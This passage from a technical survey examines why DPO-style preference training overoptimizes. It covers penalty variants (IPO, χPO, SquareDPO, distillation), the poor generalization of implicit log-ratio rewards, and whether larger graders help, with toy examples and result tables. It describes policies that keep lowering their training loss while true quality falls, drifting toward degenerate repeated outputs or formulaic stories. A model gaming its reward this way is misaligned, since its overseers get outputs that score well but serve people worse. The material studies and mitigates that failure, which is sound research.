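These examples show that DPO's penalty is weak, but they don't explain why quality falls. In the 80% example, a policy that always gives the recorded winner gives the more popular response 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model and 64% for IPO with β = 1. Quality can fall only if widening the gap affects responses outside the pair.

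### How a widening gap affects other responses

Fisch and colleagues analyze a policy that ignores word order and learns only how often to use each token. They prove that DPO moves this policy's probability from the preferred response toward strings that repeat the token that most distinguishes the preferred response from the other one.

A small example shows the effect. Each response has three tokens, and the policy picks each token independently, choosing *a* with probability p and *b* otherwise. The reference model has p = 0.5, β is 1, and in the only comparison, *aab* is preferred to *abb*.

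| p | DPO loss | Probability of *aab* | Probability of *aaa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.970 |

If *aab* is the only good response, quality rises and then falls during training, while the loss falls throughout. The label is correct, and no judge has compared *aaa* with any other response.

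IPO with β at 1 stops at p = 0.73, where the probability of *aab* is 0.144, close to its maximum. With β at 0.1, the target is so far away that the policy writes *aaa* almost every time. A finite target therefore prevents quality from declining only if it comes before the peak. This fits the finding that IPO curves are flatter than DPO's but can still decline.

In this example, the decline requires both a loss that keeps favoring a larger margin between the two responses and a policy that cannot express the preference precisely. A policy that could choose a different p for each position could raise *aab* without raising *aaa* as much.

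### Distilling a reward model

IPO sets the same target for every pair, even if the preferred response is only slightly better. Fisch and colleagues let an explicit reward model r set the target. They train it on the preference pairs and then fit the policy by minimizing

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )²

where m is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. Setting r to 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other gives IPO. The policy stops moving once it reproduces the reward model's gaps, which are finite. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the best policy under this loss is also the best one for KL-penalized reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The pairs need no labels at this stage, and the reward model need not be the same size as the policy.

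Since the reward model may be wrong, the team also tried pessimism, which means optimizing the policy against the least favorable of several plausible reward models. They show that this amounts to adding γ times KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss. This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of the reference model's responses approaches zero, so adding it to DPO's loss gives the unanimous pair a finite solution. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the preferred response gets a probability of 0.95.

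The experiments used TL;DR, and a reward model supplied the labels and later served as the gold reward. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. Policies and reward models started from the same small model, PaLM-2-XS. Distillation, especially with pessimism, clearly beat DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias, but performed about the same as they did when the data had none.

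The gain with biased data can't come from a larger grader. But if the unbounded gap were the main problem, distillation should also have helped with unbiased data, where single judgments are just as unanimous.

### Pessimism as a supervised term

A simpler kind of pessimism is to add ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this method by looking for a reward that fits the comparisons while giving the best policy as little advantage as possible over the preferred responses.

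A policy always scores zero on the penalized objective for its own implicit reward. Its advantage over the preferred responses is therefore minus their average implicit reward. Keeping the advantage small means keeping that reward high, which means making the preferred responses more likely. The loss on each pair gains the term

−βη log π(y_w | x)

where η sets the degree of pessimism. This discourages the policy from moving probability to unseen responses, but it doesn't limit the gap. For the unanimous pair, both parts of the loss are still lowest when the preferred response has all the probability.

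The team's full method, DPO-COV, combines this term with a length penalty and a correction that discounts apparently mistaken labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for two epochs on about 7,000 pairs and measured its length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. They then repeated the training with a quarter of the labels flipped.

| Training | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 25% flipped |
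|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| Plain DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Supervised term only | 5.50% | 5.92% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.38% |
| Label correction only | 7.04% | 6.80% |
| DPO-COV (all three) | 7.61% | 6.50% |

With both sets of labels, the variant with only the supervised term did worse than plain DPO. It also did worse on four of five tests of mathematics and reasoning, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (28.4% against 34.9%). These results show no sign that pessimism helps, but they don't show that it does harm either, because with only 805 prompts a win rate near 6% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points. The supervised term in DPO-COV was a tenth as strong as in the variant with that term alone, so DPO-COV's lead probably comes more from its other two parts.

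Chen and colleagues also prove that DPO-COV's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N with N comparisons. They assume that the data cover the best policy's responses well enough, that the model can represent the true reward, and that the representable rewards form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also representable. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that language models don't satisfy this kind of convexity condition, and show that the supervised term can fail without it.

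### Acting on a wrong reward

Their example has four responses. The reference model rarely produces B or C, so 100 comparisons may include neither. The learner is given that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but without comparisons it can't determine which, and it selects the wrong one. The last two columns show the best policies for the learned reward at β = 0.05, first under DPO's penalty and then under the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose.

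| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.949 |
| B | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.051 |
| D | 0.490 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The DPO and χPO policies rely on the same wrong reward. DPO's average true reward is 0.002, far below the reference model's 0.255, while χPO's is 0.474. A supervised term wouldn't help, because the right and wrong guesses give A and D the same probabilities. Raising β to about 0.2 lifts DPO to 0.42, but in a harder constructed case DPO does badly at every β.

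χPO (chi-squared preference optimization) penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence averages log z over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence, up to constants, averages z itself. A response that the policy makes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in one average and 1,000 in the other.

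By penalizing the ratio, the chi-squared penalty also restrains the policy where the learned reward is least trustworthy. Suppose the reward is off by 1 on a response with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, and correct everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is only about 0.03, but its error is 1 under a policy that always gives this response. Huang and colleagues prove that the average error grows at most with the square root of the average ratio. Here that square root is √1,000, or about 32.

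χPO penalizes the sum of the two divergences. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives a new implicit reward,

β (z + log z)

in place of β log z, so the change to the code is small. The log term has to stay because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the policy. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under DPO's penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely, compared with about 1 + R/β times under χPO's. With R at 1 and β at 0.05, those limits are 485 million and 21.

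The theory guarantees that χPO can compete with any policy the data cover well. For a chosen comparison policy and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) · √( C log(|Π| / δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, V is a limit on the implicit reward gaps, and C is the average of z over the comparison policy's responses. For the reference model, C is 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than where it started. The known guarantees for DPO require global coverage instead.

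The guarantee assumes that judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model generated the response pairs, and that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The last assumption excludes cases where the network has too little capacity.

### χPO over several epochs

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge and averaging over three random seeds.

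| β | Epochs | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With β at 0.005, DPO's summaries became nearly worthless while χPO's stayed usable. The network, data and learning rate were the same, so the different loss function explains the gap. But with β at 0.05, χPO also declined, by more than 8 points between the first and fourth epochs.

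The decline may return because the z term that χPO adds has little effect once both responses in a pair have become much less likely, and χPO then trains on that pair almost exactly as DPO would. If the preferred response falls to 5% of its reference probability and the other to 1%, the gap between them is 1.61 in DPO's log z and 1.65 in χPO's z + log z.

### A penalty that leaves out unseen responses

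χPO's loss, like DPO's, uses the ratios only of responses in the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that this matters. The derivation of either loss works just as well from an objective that penalizes changes only to those responses and leaves all others free.

Under that objective, a policy can score better by lowering the probability of the responses in the data. DPO's penalty on a response is proportional to z log z, where z is the response's probability under the policy divided by its reference probability. This penalty reaches its minimum, which is negative, when z is 0.37. The total penalty over all responses can't be negative, but the total over just a few can. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best policy gives every response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. For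 χPO the figure is 57%.

The paper's own method, SquareDPO, uses the penalty ½(log z)², which is lowest at z = 1. The implicit reward becomes

β (log z) / z

so a response that falls to half its reference probability gets twice the effective β. For a unanimous pair with β at 0.01, DPO reaches a loss of 0.01 only when the odds of the preferred response have grown by a factor of e^460. SquareDPO gets there when the other response has fallen to 1% of its reference probability, even if the preferred one hasn't changed. Its loss has no minimum either, but most of the reduction comes while the policy is still fairly close to the reference model.

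The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TL;DR with β at 0.01. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate means no change.

| Epochs | SquareDPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

The reported errors are between 0.7 and 1.3 points. SquareDPO doesn't decline, but it hardly improves on the starting model, and a policy that never changed would also stay near 50%. The hyperparameters were standard for DPO, so tuning might help SquareDPO. After one epoch, the three methods also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

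SquareDPO had a much clearer effect on probabilities. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquareDPO.

### Whether the decline goes away

χPO and SquareDPO improve results without enlarging the grader, which is evidence that grader size is not the only cause of overoptimization. The grader could still be too small, because following a poor reward less closely reduces the damage regardless of why the reward is poor. In the four-response example, a correct reward would also have prevented DPO's failure.

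χPO delayed the decline at β = 0.05 without removing it. Part of what remains may be ordinary overfitting, since four epochs train the policy on the same pairs four times, although in Huang and colleagues' runs DPO again began to decline during the first epoch.

Neither method clearly raised the best quality a policy reached. After one epoch, χPO and DPO were within each other's margin of error in both comparisons, and DPO's 51.8% is the highest figure in the SquareDPO experiment. If the loss were the main limit, a better one should raise peak quality as well as slow the later decline. So far, the new losses have mostly preserved the quality that DPO reaches early in training.

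Using a larger model didn't prevent the decline either. Between the first and fourth epochs, plain DPO lost about 17 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 18 with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at β = 0.05. DPO with an 8-billion-parameter grader can therefore still end up well below its starting point. The similar losses don't show that size is irrelevant, though, because the experiments differ in penalty strength and in what the judge compared the summaries with, and the Llama team trained only a small add-on to the network.

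## The view that log-probability ratios generalize badly as rewards

χPO and SquareDPO change the formula for the implicit reward, but the reward still depends only on how far training has changed the probability of a response's exact words. The fourth account of overoptimization starts from this dependence. Two good responses may have few words in common, and a grader that scores wording can raise one while lowering the other. A network that is large enough, trained on correct labels, could then still misjudge many responses outside its training data.

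### Two rewards from one network

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models that differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score. Both start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

The explicit reward model takes the vector h that the network produces after the last token of the response and computes

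r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where u is a vector of learned weights, one for each component of h. The implicit reward is the usual β log(π / π_ref), which depends on the network's vector before each token of the response and on the token vectors described earlier. Since u has only a few thousand components, the two graders are practically the same size.

### How one update changes other responses

Razin and colleagues worked out how much one training update on a preference pair changes the reward of another response, assuming that the network's vectors h stay fixed. Under this assumption, the explicit model learns only u, and the implicit model learns only the token vectors.

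Write h̄ for the vector of the other response, and h_w and h_l for those of the preferred and rejected responses in the pair. The explicit reward changes by

η g ( h̄ · h_w − h̄ · h_l )

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive factor that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The other response gains reward if its vector is closer to the preferred response's vector than to the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through the vectors, and language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

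The implicit reward depends on a vector at every position, so its change is a sum over pairs of positions, with i in the other response and j in the training response. Apart from smaller terms, it is

η g β² ( Σ ρ · [h̄(i) · h_w(j)] − Σ ρ · [h̄(i) · h_l(j)] )

The coefficient ρ, which has no counterpart in the explicit formula, depends on the tokens themselves. Let a be the token at position i and b the token at position j, and let p and q be the network's next-token distributions at those two positions. Then

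ρ = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v) q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, and the reward moves much as it would in an explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Synonyms fit that description, so raising the reward of a preferred response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

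For example, suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is true and has four possible one-word answers. In the training pair, "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" is the rejected one. The vectors of the finished answers differ only in one component, which measures agreement.

| Answer | In the training pair? | Starting probability | Agreement component | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
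|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | 0.4 | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| No | Rejected | 0.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Certainly | No | 0.4 | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Never | No | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

The last two columns omit constant factors, so values are comparable only within a column. The explicit model carries the preference over to the two new answers, whereas the implicit rewards of "Certainly" and "Never" fall by exactly the same amount.

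### A theorem about unseen tokens

That equality holds in general under the theorem's assumptions, which are that the vectors h are fixed, every training response is a single token, both graders can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. Razin and colleagues prove that both graders then fit the training set perfectly. But on pairs of single-token responses unseen in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step, however informative the vectors are. Each update changes the implicit rewards of all unseen answers to a prompt by the same amount. Since these rewards all start at zero, they remain tied, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

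The explicit model can do better. As training continues, u turns toward the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, and the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. If the vectors are badly organized, there may be few such pairs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an explicit model will generalize well.

The implicit model has enough capacity to rank "Certainly" above "Never". In this setting it trains one vector for every token in the vocabulary, while the explicit model trains a single vector, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 50,000 times as many trainable numbers. Some settings of those numbers would give the correct ranking, but gradient descent doesn't reach them because the training pairs contain nothing that separates the two words. Many policies fit the same comparisons, and which one training reaches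 depends partly on how the grader computes its reward.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of fixed vectors. The displacement experiments trained whole networks, and training them to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability to other spellings of "yes" that weren't in the pair, so real networks do carry over some of what they learn to related tokens. Razin and colleagues also cite a more favorable theorem by Im and Li, which shows under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the possible responses stay the same.

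A tie between two implicit rewards also has a limited effect on the policy, because it means that training hasn't changed the odds between the two answers. If the reference model was four times as likely to say "Certainly" as "Never", so is the policy. The theorem therefore describes a failure to learn, which by itself wouldn't make the policy worse than it was before training.

### Paraphrased answers

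Razin and colleagues next trained all of each network's weights. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers always agreed. The team wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: never", and trained on 80 prompts. They then tested both graders on rewordings of these answers, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

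Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, even on 40 new prompts. On the reworded answers, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, while the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 2%. These figures are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit reward ranked nearly every pair backwards, which is worse than the ties in the theorem. The choice of words probably contributed. Both of the reworded agreeing answers begin with "My". In the training data, two of the four disagreeing answers begin that way and none of the agreeing ones do. Training would therefore tend to make "My" a less likely opening, and the implicit reward includes the probability of the opening word. The implicit reward was still relying on surface wording, which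 the explicit models avoided after training on the same answers. But 2% is a poor guide to how implicit rewards handle ordinary paraphrases.

### Chat and math

The larger experiments used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained each as both an explicit and an implicit reward model, separately on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly.

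The test sets included UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and math and code problems from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three random seeds.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on math | Implicit, trained on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
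| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The clearest support for the view comes from reward models trained on math. Explicit and implicit models both scored 97% on new pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's math problems, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same domain in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

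Among the graders trained on chat, the explicit models scored higher on every version of UltraFeedback, but changes of wording didn't generally widen their lead. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7. Translation into French lowered them by 10.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. Most of the gap was already present on the original test set. Razin and colleagues explain this by arguing that new examples of the same kind are also a change of wording, since they resemble the training examples in meaning but differ in their tokens. The results are consistent with their theory, but they would look much the same if explicit models were generally better at learning preferences from 2,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had found such an advantage when data were scarce.

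The result reversed when the domain changed. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 72.0% on the math and code tests, compared with 62.1% for the explicit ones. After training on math, the implicit models were 14 points better on code, although neither kind could rank chat responses. On RewardBench's math problems, the explicit models scored 47 points higher or 22 points lower than the implicit ones, depending on the training data. The evidence therefore suggests only that log-ratios generalize badly to new wordings of familiar material. Razin and colleagues leave open why log-ratios do well on unfamiliar material.

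The team used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to test other explanations for the gap. An implicit reward uses vectors from the middle of a response, where the meaning is incomplete, so they gave an explicit model the average of the vectors from all positions. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the pattern. An experiment on finding cycles in graphs gave evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they must also learn to generate good responses.

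The team also trained generative graders, which receive a response, answer whether it is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on chat, these graders scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.6% on its reworded versions, close to the explicit models. Their reward is also a token's probability, but that token is a verdict on the response, so the weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens.

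### Earlier tests on new data

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a DPO policy would generalize compared with an explicit reward, though its first results looked similar for the two. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

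On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model in only 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues reported that the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

They also tested changes in responses and prompts separately, using the smaller Gemma model. To change only the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had a Llama 3 model write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

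These findings agree only partly with those of Razin and colleagues, who found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback itself and an advantage for implicit models in new domains. The small training sets in the later study may explain the first difference. As for the second, going from Reddit posts to news articles is a smaller change than going from chat to code, since the task is still to write a good summary. A loss of 3% is also a much weaker objection to implicit rewards than the near-total failure on reworded answers.

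### RMGAP

The recent benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests whether a grader adjusts to what a prompt asks for. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, they then made a prompt that it suits best. One prompt asks for a definition of armed robbery for legal documents, while another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention.

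Each of the four responses is the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A grader that ignored the prompt and always ranked the responses in the same order would therefore get 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The table shows five of the 24 graders that Zhou and Li tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Grader | Type | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
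|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The two DPO-trained models did only slightly better than a grader that ignores the prompt. Zhou and Li conclude that explicit reward models make better evaluators than DPO policies. But the models in this comparison mostly come from different teams that used different training data, so the gaps aren't due to the form of the reward alone. The explicit models range from chance to 70%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two Tülu models.

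Those two models allow a closer comparison because both come from the research institute Ai2. The model pages for *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM* and *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO* list the same preference dataset, so different data probably don't explain the 7-point gap between them, but the scoring method might. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on these models, Ai2 used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. Zhou and Li added up the log-ratios without dividing. The benchmark's shortest style averages 528 tokens and its longest 1,117, so length can affect Zhou and Li's score in a way it didn't affect the reward Ai2 trained.

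Another result suggests that token probabilities can contain useful information about how well a response suits a prompt. Zhou and Li also scored responses by their log-probability under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, without subtracting a reference model's log-probability. This method, which gave the most weight to the first tokens, ranked 61.3% of pairs correctly, more than either DPO model. One possible reason is that a reference model already assigns higher probability to suitable responses, and the log-ratio subtracts this difference. However, the methods use different models and token weights, and removing the reference model made little difference in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

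### Whether poor ranking causes the decline

These experiments show that parameter count is a poor measure of a reward model's quality. Networks of the same size, trained on the same pairs, differed by 47 points on one test because they computed the score differently. The experiments don't show that DPO policies get worse because their implicit rewards rank responses badly.

A policy can improve even though its implicit reward ranks some responses badly. In the example with four answers, the reward doesn't distinguish "Certainly" from "Never", but the update still makes "Yes" more likely and both disagreeing answers less likely. "Certainly" also becomes less likely, but it loses less probability than "Yes" gains, so the policy agrees more often, as the training pair was meant to achieve. The reward's error would do harm only if the lost probability went to worse responses.

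Measured accuracy is also only loosely related to the quality of the trained policy. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the two for DPO's implicit rewards. For explicit reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, but equally accurate models produced policies of different quality. It concluded that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization. *R-Align* (2026) found a similarly weak relation for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A score that also measured whether the reasoning was sound predicted policy quality much better.

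*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful in reinforcement learning, while ordinary accuracy counts all errors equally. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually improved the metric's correlation with policy quality, but the correlation could still be weak. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that, as with DPO, accuracy can also mislead when the policy's responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

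An account of overoptimization also has to explain why quality rises before it falls. Reliance on wording might do little harm while the policy's responses still resemble the training data, but more harm later. Razin and colleagues suggest that this reliance could help explain why DPO often does worse than the two-stage pipeline, but they measured the accuracy of graders, not the quality of policies during training. Log-ratios also can't be necessary for overoptimization, because the explicit reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments produced the same rise and fall.

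Lin and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then continued for two rounds on fresh responses labeled by either the model's implicit reward or a separate explicit reward model of the same size. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Grader that labels the new responses | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
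|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The explicit grader produced the better policy, which suggests its more accurate rankings helped. But quality rose in both rounds with both graders, so the experiment can't show whether better ranking would prevent or delay a decline.

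## Whether a larger grader helps when the policy stays the same size

A DPO policy is its own grader, so changing the grader's size while the policy stays the same size requires a separate grader. This grader can pick the best of several policy responses (best-of-N), score the policy's responses for reinforcement learning, or label new response pairs from the policy for online DPO.

Online DPO with an external grader is the closest of these methods to ordinary DPO, because the policy still learns through its own implicit reward. If a larger grader improves the policy, the policy must have been able to represent better preferences than the smaller grader provided.

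### Choosing among summaries

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) mainly studied why online training beats offline DPO, but they also varied the grader's size in best-of-N sampling. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, both as policies and as explicit reward models. They then used the reward models to pick from the policies' samples, and GPT-4o to judge the picks.

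A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one gave no discernible gain. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

The test was limited, though. The reward models differed in size by a factor of five, while those of Gao and colleagues differed by a factor of 1,000. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where a policy almost always produces its most likely token, so the candidate summaries of a post were probably very similar. And best-of-N changes a policy only slightly. Picking from 25 samples, for example, gives a KL divergence of at most log 25 − 24/25, or about 2.3, a small fraction of what DPO policies reach on the same dataset.

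At such short distances, even a grader that is much better at longer ones may show little advantage. In the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, a larger grader would lower b. If α/b starts at 3 and b falls by a fifth, the gain in gold reward is only 3% larger at a distance of 1.5 (a KL divergence of about 2.3), but 40% larger at 7.4, where the smaller grader's curve peaks. Best-of-N follows a somewhat different curve, so this is only an illustration, but the result on summaries may not hold under heavier optimization.

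### Judges of five sizes for creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO with judges as graders. A judge is a language model that reads two responses and names the better one. The team took pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as preferred. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these labels.

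There were two kinds of judges. Answer-Only judges give a verdict immediately and were trained with supervised learning. Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The gold judge rated the policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. These are the peak scores of a policy with 4 billion parameters:

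| Judge size | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1,488 | about 1,350 |
| 8 billion | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14 billion | 1,719 | 1,451 |

With Answer-Only judges, the policy kept improving as the judge grew well beyond the policy's size. The 14-billion-parameter judge produced a policy 231 points better than the one produced by the equal-sized judge, which corresponds to winning 79% of comparisons. The policy could evidently use better preferences than a judge of its own size supplied. Thinking judges helped more at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion, but increasing them to 14 billion didn't help further.

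Enlarging the policy raised scores about as much as enlarging the judge. Under the 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,736, the highest score in the study, although it was twice the size of its judge. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge's capacity relative to the policy's limits the score. A fit to all 16 combinations of sizes and judge types used each run's average score over its five best checkpoints. With Answer-Only judges, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and each doubling of the policy's size with a gain of 176. With Thinking judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit has six coefficients for 16 results, so it summarizes these runs but is not a basis for predicting others.

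The six best runs all peaked in roughly the last 40 steps, so they show the highest quality reached under each judge but not how long a larger judge would delay the decline.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges on held-out pairs at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked at 1,048 under a Thinking judge and 1,013 under an Answer-Only one. Across all eight settings, policies trained with Answer-Only judges scored 126 points higher on average, and the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero in five.

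Higher accuracy also did not always mean a better policy within a single judge's training. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues caution that the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differ in training method. The team trained one policy per setting, so the intervals reflect only the resampling of recorded comparisons, not variation between training runs. The gold judge is itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so the Answer-Only judges may share its preferences. High scores also coincided with formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only checkpoint began with the same line.

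The team asked a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the policy from the Answer-Only judge in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The team calls this inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which kind of judge is better, but it is evidence against gaps as large as those the gold judge found. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the Answer-Only policy's 269-point lead under the gold judge implies that it should win about 82% of comparisons, but it won 25 of 40 under the second judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the implied rate is about 68%, and it won 17 of 40. Both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals for the second judge.

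This check compared kinds of judge, not sizes. The benefit of a larger judge in this study therefore rests on the gold judge alone.

### Larger graders in reinforcement learning

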